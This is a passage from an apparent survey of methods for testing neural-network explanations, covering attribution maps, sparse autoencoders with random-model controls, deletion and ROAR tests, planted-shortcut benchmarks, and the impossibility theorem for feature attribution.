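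For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a method that looks for the smallest set of inputs whose removal destroys the output would show both inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, it would show only one, because removing either input lowers the output, while a method that looks for the smallest set that preserves the output would show both. A short explanation therefore needs two checks: whether the output survives when only the highlighted parts remain, and whether it changes when only they are removed. The five inputs highlighted for the mean fail the first check, since the output falls to 0.05. The single input highlighted for the maximum passes the first check but fails the second.

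### The neurosurgeons' preference

Readers may still prefer a sparser map. In *The XAI alignment problem*, which argues against judging explanations by plausibility, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) describe their earlier study of neurosurgeons who used a model to grade brain tumours from medical images. The doctors preferred maps that left out some relevant regions to maps that included unexpected ones, which they found confusing and hard to interpret. But some doctors also asked why a map highlighted certain plausible regions and not others.

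The maps the doctors preferred were more plausible as well as shorter, because "relevant" and "unexpected" here refer to what doctors consider important, not to what the model used. Suppose a model bases 60% of its score on the bright rim of a tumour and 40% on a scanner mark outside the brain. An accurate map would include the mark, which is the kind of unexpected region the doctors disliked, and they would mind it less if the map left the mark out. Designers who followed this preference would remove the region that shows something is wrong with the model.

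### Sparse autoencoders

The same question arises for language models, but researchers mostly look for sparsity inside them. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model represents every token by a long list of numbers, called its activity. Each number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things.

A popular explanation is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, define it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and the directions overlap, which causes little confusion if only a few features are active at once. If this is right, one could recover the features by rewriting the activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder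 learns to do this. Its encoder decides how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \Big].$$

Newer versions drop the penalty and set the number of active features directly. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 73,728 features to represent activity of 2,304 numbers, and might use 160 of those features for each token.

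The penalty imposes sparse structure as well as finding it. Suppose the directions are fixed, perpendicular and of length 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$. If the activity contains an amount $a$ of some feature, the best value for $z$ is $a - 0.1$, or 0 if $a$ is smaller than 0.1. A single feature with an amount of 1 therefore gets a value of 0.9. A hundred features with an amount of 0.1 each have the same total activity, measured by squared length, but they all get a value of 0.

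A description can be sparse and fairly accurate and still consist of the wrong parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested this on artificial activity with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the real features, and made each example from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. A real feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

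When a few features were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance in the activity, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each example, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another kind, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features in that case, though it explained 67% of the variance.

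The features in this test occurred independently of one another, unlike features in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be even harder. The result shows that good reconstruction from the right number of parts is only weak evidence that a method has found the correct ones.

### Labels for features

Labeling tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to do it. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, one model receives up to 15 passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model receives only this label and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The feature's interpretability score is the share of passages the second model classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

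EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open software for labelling features, found that language models wrote labels similar to those written by people. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with 2024 models would cost \$1,300 to \$8,500, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods.

The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model uses the feature. If a feature is active whenever the word "small" appears, the label "the word small" will score almost perfectly, even if the later layers don't use the feature.

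### Features of untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the randomisation tests for attribution maps to these scores. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
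- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for each version, allowing 32 active features per token, and labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. To score each label, they had a language model judge whether the tokens marked in passages of text were the ones that activated the feature.

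For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The two versions were also closer to each other than to the control on several other measures, including how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activity. The result was weaker in the smallest models, where the random versions did noticeably worse.

The control suggests why random models do so well. Each time a word appears, it still enters a random network as much the same input, so it leaves a recognisable trace in the network's activity that an autoencoder can find. Among the published examples from random models, one feature responds to "trainers", another to "tasks" and another to "small". Automatic labels can also make a feature seem more sophisticated than it is. One feature of a random network is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving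 Solutions", but its label describes nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Critics made much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, whose title compares the result to a famous brain scan of a dead fish. One commenter argued that single-token features are the easiest to label and that random models have plenty of them, so random models score about the same as trained ones even though their features are worse. The discussion also quotes a 2023 control experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, such as "span" and "file", but could make little sense of the others.

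This reply explains the result, but if features that merely detect words can produce a high average score, the score cannot show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim no more than that, and they do not say that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also point out that the features of a random network may describe it correctly, since the network does pass on information about its input.

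They also found a measure that does separate the two cases. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is 0 if a single token accounts for all of it and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features with high entropy had accurate labels. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and the features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor labels. High entropy alone is not enough to separate the cases, because the control had the highest entropy. The random models lacked features that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate labels.

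### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control in 2026. They kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder was random, so chance determined which patterns of activity each feature responded to. Training could adjust only how strong a response had to be to count and what the feature added to the reconstruction.

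The table shows the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the two probing columns, the researchers picked the one or five features that best indicated some property of a text, such as whether a review is positive, and trained a simple classifier on them. Random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces the feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

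| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained version was significantly better than the random versions in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one feature and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Their conclusion that the random versions match the trained one is therefore too strong. They had only three runs of each, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

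A direction kept "near random" can still change a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, probing with one feature still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. These scores evidently depend less on learned directions than one would hope.

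The effect on the labels depends on which part of the autoencoder is random. The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version with near-random directions. But that version had a fully trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore improves the labels, although even a random one produces some convincing features. Shi and colleagues note that none of these controls removes everything the autoencoder learned.

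Other tests suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity, using CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, an established measure. The trained autoencoders scored clearly higher on the paper's own measures, which match features to concepts that people have annotated, and on one other measure. Agreement with human concepts is useful, but it does not show that the network uses the features.

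Shi and colleagues also describe an audit by Chanin (2026) of a common benchmark. On one of the benchmark's tests, a dictionary of real features with exactly correct activity scored worse than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

### Activity that the features leave out

A short explanation of the mean of 100 inputs left out 95% of the output. What an autoencoder leaves out is easy to calculate, because it is the difference $x - \hat x$, but researchers measure its importance in ways that are not comparable. Shi and colleagues collected several figures:

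- Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity of a middle layer, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.
- In an Anthropic study from 2025, researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer model with sparse features and traced how these influenced one another. About 39% of the influence ran through error terms, which stand for whatever the features miss.
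- In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that such tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance only slowly. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the unexplained share in one layer of Gemma 2 9B roughly follows $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of features. By this formula, going from 100,000 features to a million reduces the share from about 26% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might have a lower one.

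The share of variance an autoencoder leaves unexplained does not show how much of the model's behaviour it misses, because activity that varies a lot may have little effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the activity for a concept into a small component, chosen for its influence on the model's words, and a remainder. The small component typically made up 6–7% of the variance. Swapping in another concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping in its remainder. No outside group seems to have replicated this yet. If the result holds more widely, an autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance could miss far more of what affects the model's behaviour than one that explains 65%.

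### Practical tasks

Another way to judge the features is to use them in practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team presented negative results for sparse autoencoders on such tasks and said it would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Other groups reached similar conclusions that year. According to Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on autoencoder features under four difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. Under every condition, these classifiers did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, though they did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of detecting concepts and steering a model's output, and found that autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods such as prompting.

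These results are a good reason not to use an autoencoder for such tasks, but they are weaker evidence about whether its features describe the model. A classifier trained directly on the activity can use information that the autoencoder leaves out, and it learns from labelled examples which information is relevant. An autoencoder learns its features without labels for the task.

### Results in the features' favour

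The best evidence that autoencoders recover something the model has learned comes from board games, where researchers know what the model has to keep track of. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a language model that had learned chess from written lists of moves, then used the features to reconstruct where the pieces were. The reconstructions scored 0.85 out of 1 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. On a stricter test, in which they looked for a single feature for each property of the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11.

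So the random model clearly fails here. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its words are both rare and meaningful, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be rare. A feature that detects a single written move also gives little information about the whole board. But the autoencoders missed a lot of the information in the model's activity, since simple classifiers trained on that activity scored 0.98 on both tests.

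The board score can mislead too. In the first layer, where the model had little information about the board, the features still scored 0.52, because many pieces were on their starting squares. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

Other evidence comes from changing the features and watching the output. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They tested whether changing a few features could switch the model's answer as a different sentence would. An autoencoder with a random decoder did much worse than trained ones, whereas in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, autoencoders with near-random directions did not.

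Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of this behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This supports the idea that the model's computation is sparser in features than in neurons. But the count of 100 excludes the error terms, and removing some of these severely disrupted the model.

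### When sparsity is evidence

A sparse explanation from a method that enforces sparsity is not evidence that the model is sparse. Such evidence could come from the two checks used in the examples of the mean and the maximum, where one keeps only the highlighted parts and the other removes only those parts. Marks and colleagues' features pass something like the first check only when the error terms are left in place.

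Comparing two models with the same method and settings helps as well, as it did with the noise in the maps of pruned networks.

Another useful check is to raise the limit on how many parts the explanation can include. If a model really uses five inputs, raising the limit from five to fifty should add only parts with scores near zero. If it computes the mean of 100 inputs, the explanation keeps growing until it includes all 100. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), in work that Shi and colleagues review, ran a test of this kind on a language model with about 67 million parameters. They split its weights, rather than its activity, into simple pieces, and trained the split so that most pieces could be removed for any given token without changing the output. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard number, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000.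 With transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

A stable count is better evidence about the model than one that changes with the limit, though it may still depend on how strongly training rewards small numbers, as the mask for the mean did. The split also failed a strict version of the first check. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, they found some whose removal changed the model's output drastically.

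## Testing explanations against known model behaviour

Researchers can test an explanation without relying on anyone's opinion by removing the parts of the input it marks as most important, or putting them back, and seeing how the model's output changes. Deletion and insertion, two common tests of attribution maps, work this way. *RISE* (2018) introduced them on the grounds that human judges cannot tell whether an explanation shows the true cause of a network's decision.

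### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests both start with the highest-ranked pixels and record the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger one for insertion.

Suppose a network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9, and we remove a quarter of the photograph at a time, following one map's ranking. If the probability falls to 0.3 after the first step and is 0.1 after each of the other three, the area under the probability curve is 0.25. With another map's ranking, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, giving a larger, and therefore worse, area of 0.675.

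Deletion tests show the network photographs with holes in them, which it never saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters for ResNet-50, which labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, and it was right 63.53% of the time. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unfamiliar. A map could get a good deletion score just by selecting pixels whose removal quickly makes the photograph look strange to the network.

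### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and draw an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
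4. Measure its accuracy on the test pictures with the same alterations. Repeat the training five times and take the average.
5. Compare the result with that of removing random pixels. A better map should cause a larger fall in accuracy.

The test used ImageNet and collections of food and bird photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, at every percentage and on all three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages maps, did no better than random removal, and it did worse than a single map for both gradients and integrated gradients. But two variants did far better than random removal. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

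Part of the failure may come from how the researchers ranked the pixels. Squaring the scores of a single map, without averaging, was enough to make the three basic methods perform slightly better than random removal. Squaring cannot change the order of scores that are all positive, so the original ranking probably put pixels with strongly negative scores last. If three pixels score 5, 1 and −8, the third ranks last by signed score but first by squared score.

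### What the retrained network shows

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network rather than the original. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, they say, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the picture. Their main finding, that popular maps do worse than random removal, falls under this second, less conclusive case.

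They defended retraining with an artificial example, which also shows its limits. It has 16 inputs of the form

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{10},$$

where $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is a distractor that affects all the inputs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is separate noise. For 12 of the inputs $a_i$ is 0, so they contain nothing about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed these 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until the 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had rewarded a completely wrong ranking.

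But the 12 inputs are suppressor variables, like the heartbeat channel. The distractor is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a good linear predictor will normally use the 12 inputs to estimate the distractor and subtract it. The original predictor did this, so it fails without them. The retrained predictor still works because the other four inputs are enough to cancel the distractor. So the test without retraining correctly showed that the original predictor relied on the 12 inputs, and ROAR correctly showed where the data contain information about the label.

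ROAR also favours maps that highlight solid patches. A missing pixel usually has almost the same colour as its neighbours, so a new network can fill the gaps and still recognise the bird when the top-ranked half of the pixels is removed in a checkerboard pattern. Removing only the top fifth can delete the bird entirely if those pixels form a single patch covering it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports evidence of this bias on CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the picture was gone, whereas Grad-CAM, which produces soft blobs, did well. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but caught up once the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias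 towards blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so this bias may explain some of that success.

The test therefore tends to favour the smooth, object-shaped maps that people like, even though it was designed to exclude human preferences. Researchers still rely on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends validating maps from the RISE method with insertion and deletion or ROAR. It also recommends checking whether the maps overlap with regions that experts have marked, though this measures only plausibility.

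### The caption experiment

Researchers can avoid altered pictures by building a network so that they know what it relies on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this by training networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the photograph, and in others a random word replaced it with some probability, up to 100%. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network used the image more than the caption.

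Each of 50 people then did six tasks about one network. In each task, they saw four photographs with their attribution maps, drawn with either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the correct answer, the other did not.

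For cabs, the image was supposed to matter more than the caption. People thought the caption mattered more for the network trained with captions that always matched, and saw no clear difference for the one trained with captions that were always random.

The second mistake is more serious than the first. A random caption carries no information about the class, so the network had no reason to use it. But if the captions always match, high accuracy without them shows only that the network can classify from the image alone. It might still follow the caption when there is one, in which case people read the map correctly. Testing the network on a picture of a cab captioned "cucumber" would show whether it does. The researchers call their known answer "approximated". The experiment also cannot show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them.

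The paper's own method, TCAV, did better. The user collects examples of a concept, such as captions, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the network's activity that separates them from random examples. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of a class for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. These scores closely followed the approximate answer. But they show only whether the class score rises, not by how much. If, in every picture, a step towards "caption" raises it by 0.001 and a step towards "cab" raises it by 5, both concepts score 1.

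### Making a network use a planted feature

A network may ignore a planted feature if other features also predict the label well. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks on combinations of objects and backgrounds to control which should matter more. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argued that a network in such a test could rely on the background alone, even when the object also predicts the label. They found that on a similar dataset of dogs and birds, a network could be accurate using only the animal or only the background, so nobody could say which one a correct attribution map should highlight.

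Zhou and colleagues remove the alternatives by changing the labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it. A network that does not use the planted feature can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\ 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, which limits accuracy to 50%. A mark, such as a watermark, is then added to all the pictures with one of the new labels. A network that is right more than 95% of the time must be using the mark.

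In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of mark in the pictures, including blur and a change of brightness. About 70 networks passed 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should have been in the area that the mark could affect, but no method managed this consistently. When that area made up 40% of the picture, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map.

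The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network may check a corner for the watermark and output "no" if the corner is empty, so the empty corner is the reason for the output. Zhou and colleagues therefore count that corner as part of the correct map, though a viewer might easily mistake a highlighted empty corner for noise.

They also tested attention weights on text. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The trained network was right more than 97% of the time, but these words, which made up 7.9% of the text, received only 8.6% of its attention weights. This is possibly because the network reads the whole sentence in both directions before it calculates attention, so the numbers for a neighbouring word can contain information about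 the "the" beside it. The weights might correctly describe that stage of the calculation and still mislead anyone who reads them as scores for words.

### Simulated rules

A real network might combine several clues. To test explanations in such cases, Kim and colleagues, who devised the baseball bat example, made small pictures that could contain a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. They trained networks to follow seven rules. Two rules depended on a single object, for example "answer yes if the large box is present". The other five depended on more than one. One of these required the network to check for the large box if the small box was present, and to read the letter otherwise.

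The researchers grouped the pictures by the objects they contained and checked that each network answered correctly on new pictures from every group. Some groups differed in only one object, so comparing a network's answers across groups showed which objects changed the answer. An attribution map succeeded if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects.

For the two simple rules, most of the ten methods passed this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of one method, DeepLIFT, succeeded for both rules in every group that contained relevant and irrelevant objects. For the five complex rules, a method succeeded in every such group only once. The maps from integrated gradients highlighted almost every object in a picture, whichever rule the network followed. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues show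 maps for four networks and ask whether any relies only on the letter, which two of them do. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the results got worse.

The scoring may be unfair to the gradient. The objects appear at random positions, so if the rule is "yes if there is a large box", drawing a box in an empty part of the picture would change the answer. The network has to respond to changes there, so some gradient on the black background could be accurate. Under the test, a map should divide the credit among the objects present, but the gradient measures how the network's score responds to small changes.

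### Planted shortcuts and false alarms

A method that always highlights conspicuous marks would do well in a test where the network always uses the mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore compared networks that use a mark with networks that do not in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the mark if adding it to other pictures changed the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

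The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) between the maps for pictures with a tag and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The researchers consider 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network does not | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
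| Dog breeds, network uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, network does not | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation does best on networks that use the tag, but it also gives the most false alarms, as expected from a method that redraws the edges in a photograph. For dogs, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better when the network did not use the tag. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the network relied on it.

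Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether maps could warn someone who does not suspect a shortcut and looks only at pictures without it. They compared the two kinds of network on such pictures and concluded that the maps could not. For hand X-rays and the tag, the similarity between the networks' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak on their own scale. The lower figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two separately trained normal networks are. In any case, a faithful map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise drawing the map for a picture that contains the suspected mark, and for the class that goes with it.

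*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. Bastings and colleagues ran a similar planted-shortcut test on text in 2021. Adebayo and colleagues summarise that test as showing that how well a method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

### Choosing a method by axioms

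Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid experiments altogether. Besides completeness, they asked for two properties.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The gradient fails this requirement because saturation can make it 0 for a feature that has raised the output.

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same scores to any two networks that have the same output for every input. Guided backpropagation does not meet this requirement. The functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ are identical, and both have a gradient of 1 when $x$ is positive. In the second, guided backpropagation lets the signal of 2 through and blocks the signal of −1, so it gives a score of 2 instead of 1.

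These are good reasons to be wary of a method that fails, but a method that passes may still not be useful. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that integrated gradients satisfies such axioms and still does poorly on ROAR. That is weak evidence, because ROAR is biased towards solid patches. A mathematical result shows the limits of the axioms more clearly.

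### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's attribution score shows how the model's output would change if the feature changed slightly. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

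The simplest case has one input, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. These three models all have an output of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value:

| Model | Attribution score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at ½, then stays there | 1 | 0 |

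A small increase in the input raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. All three models have the same score, so no way of interpreting the score can distinguish them.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means here that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. This brings the problem back to one input at a time. The theorem has two conditions:

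- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user wants to test inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this.

Suppose the user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and applies any rule to the scores. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, for whichever model with that behaviour it handles worst, and let $p_1$ be the same for the second. Then

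$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than a coin toss does.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and the theorem does not show how often the scores mislead for models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. This condition alone does not ensure a rate in that range. For $n = 2$, a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability gives about 31%, but a baseline fixed at 0.8, much closer to the input, gives about 2%.

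In experiments with trained networks, predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether increasing a feature would increase the output and on whether the output was sensitive to that feature. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. No method was much better than guessing on images, but the experiments tested one pixel at a time, and few people would use a saliency map that way.

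The scores still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but they don't measure what a small change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest measuring that directly, by making such changes many times and looking at the output. Testing a watermark this way requires changing it, so someone must already suspect that it matters.

### Who decides what the correct map is

Tests with planted features don't rely on human annotations, but the tester still decides what counts as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues include in it the empty corner where a watermark could have been, while Kim and colleagues mark only objects that are present. Adebayo and colleagues' ideal map highlights only the tag. Their criterion shows that the tag usually overrides everything else, but a network could also use the bones when both indicate the same class, and a faithful map would then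 not match the ideal one.

These choices are easier to check than a belief about how a network recognises goldfinches. Anyone can add the tag, remove the bones or compare groups that differ in one box. Random labels provide the strongest check because they leave the network no useful clue except the planted one, but the network then learns an artificial task. Kim and colleagues argue that a method that fails on simple pictures will do no better on real ones, which is reasonable but has not been proved. Success is harder to generalise, since a method that finds a watermark could still miss a blur.

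Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend first testing the maps on networks that are certain to use a feature like the one the user worries about. A hospital could plant a tag in its own X-rays, give them random labels, train a network and see how often the maps show the tag. It could then measure the rate of false alarms on a second set of networks that ignore the tag. It needs both error rates before using maps to judge a real network.

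The same approach works for language models. Researchers used the artificial activity with 3,200 known features and the model that learned chess to test sparse autoencoders against answers they already knew. The scoring methods can be tested this way too. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing so for any indirect measure of explanation quality, and Chanin's 2026 audit of a benchmark for sparse autoencoders did it.

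## Whether explanations should be judged by the people who use them

Tests against known model behaviour don't measure whether explanations help the people who use them. A hospital can measure how often its attribution maps miss a planted tag and how often they raise a false alarm, and still not know whether the maps help its doctors. Some researchers think this is a serious omission, because explanations are made for people, and a standard that excludes them may favour maps that nobody can use.

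### Maps as abstractions

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is "not a productive goal" for attribution methods. A printout of a network's weights would describe the network completely, but almost nobody could learn anything from it. An attribution map is readable because it leaves out most of that information. Boggust and colleagues compare faithfulness to test accuracy, a single number that doesn't show which pictures a network gets wrong. Developers still find accuracy useful, and they add other measures when they need to know more.

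Boggust and colleagues therefore propose describing each method by nine properties, on a short standard form called a saliency card. Some are practical, such as how long the method takes and whether it gives the same map twice. Two concern how the map responds to changes in the input and in the model. The last three concern the reader: how few parts the map highlights, whether it makes the model look more certain than it is, and how easily people understand what the scores represent.

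Boggust and colleagues discussed these properties with three radiologists, using chest X-rays as the example. Radiologists are used to background noise and take it into account when they judge how certain a measurement is, so a map without noise could look more certain to them than it should. They were less familiar with methods that give a different result on each run. The researchers concluded that the plain gradient, though noisy, might suit radiologists better than LIME. Three interviews cannot establish what radiologists in general need, and the neurosurgeons described earlier preferred maps without unexpected regions, but the interviews do suggest that asking users does not always favor cleaner maps.

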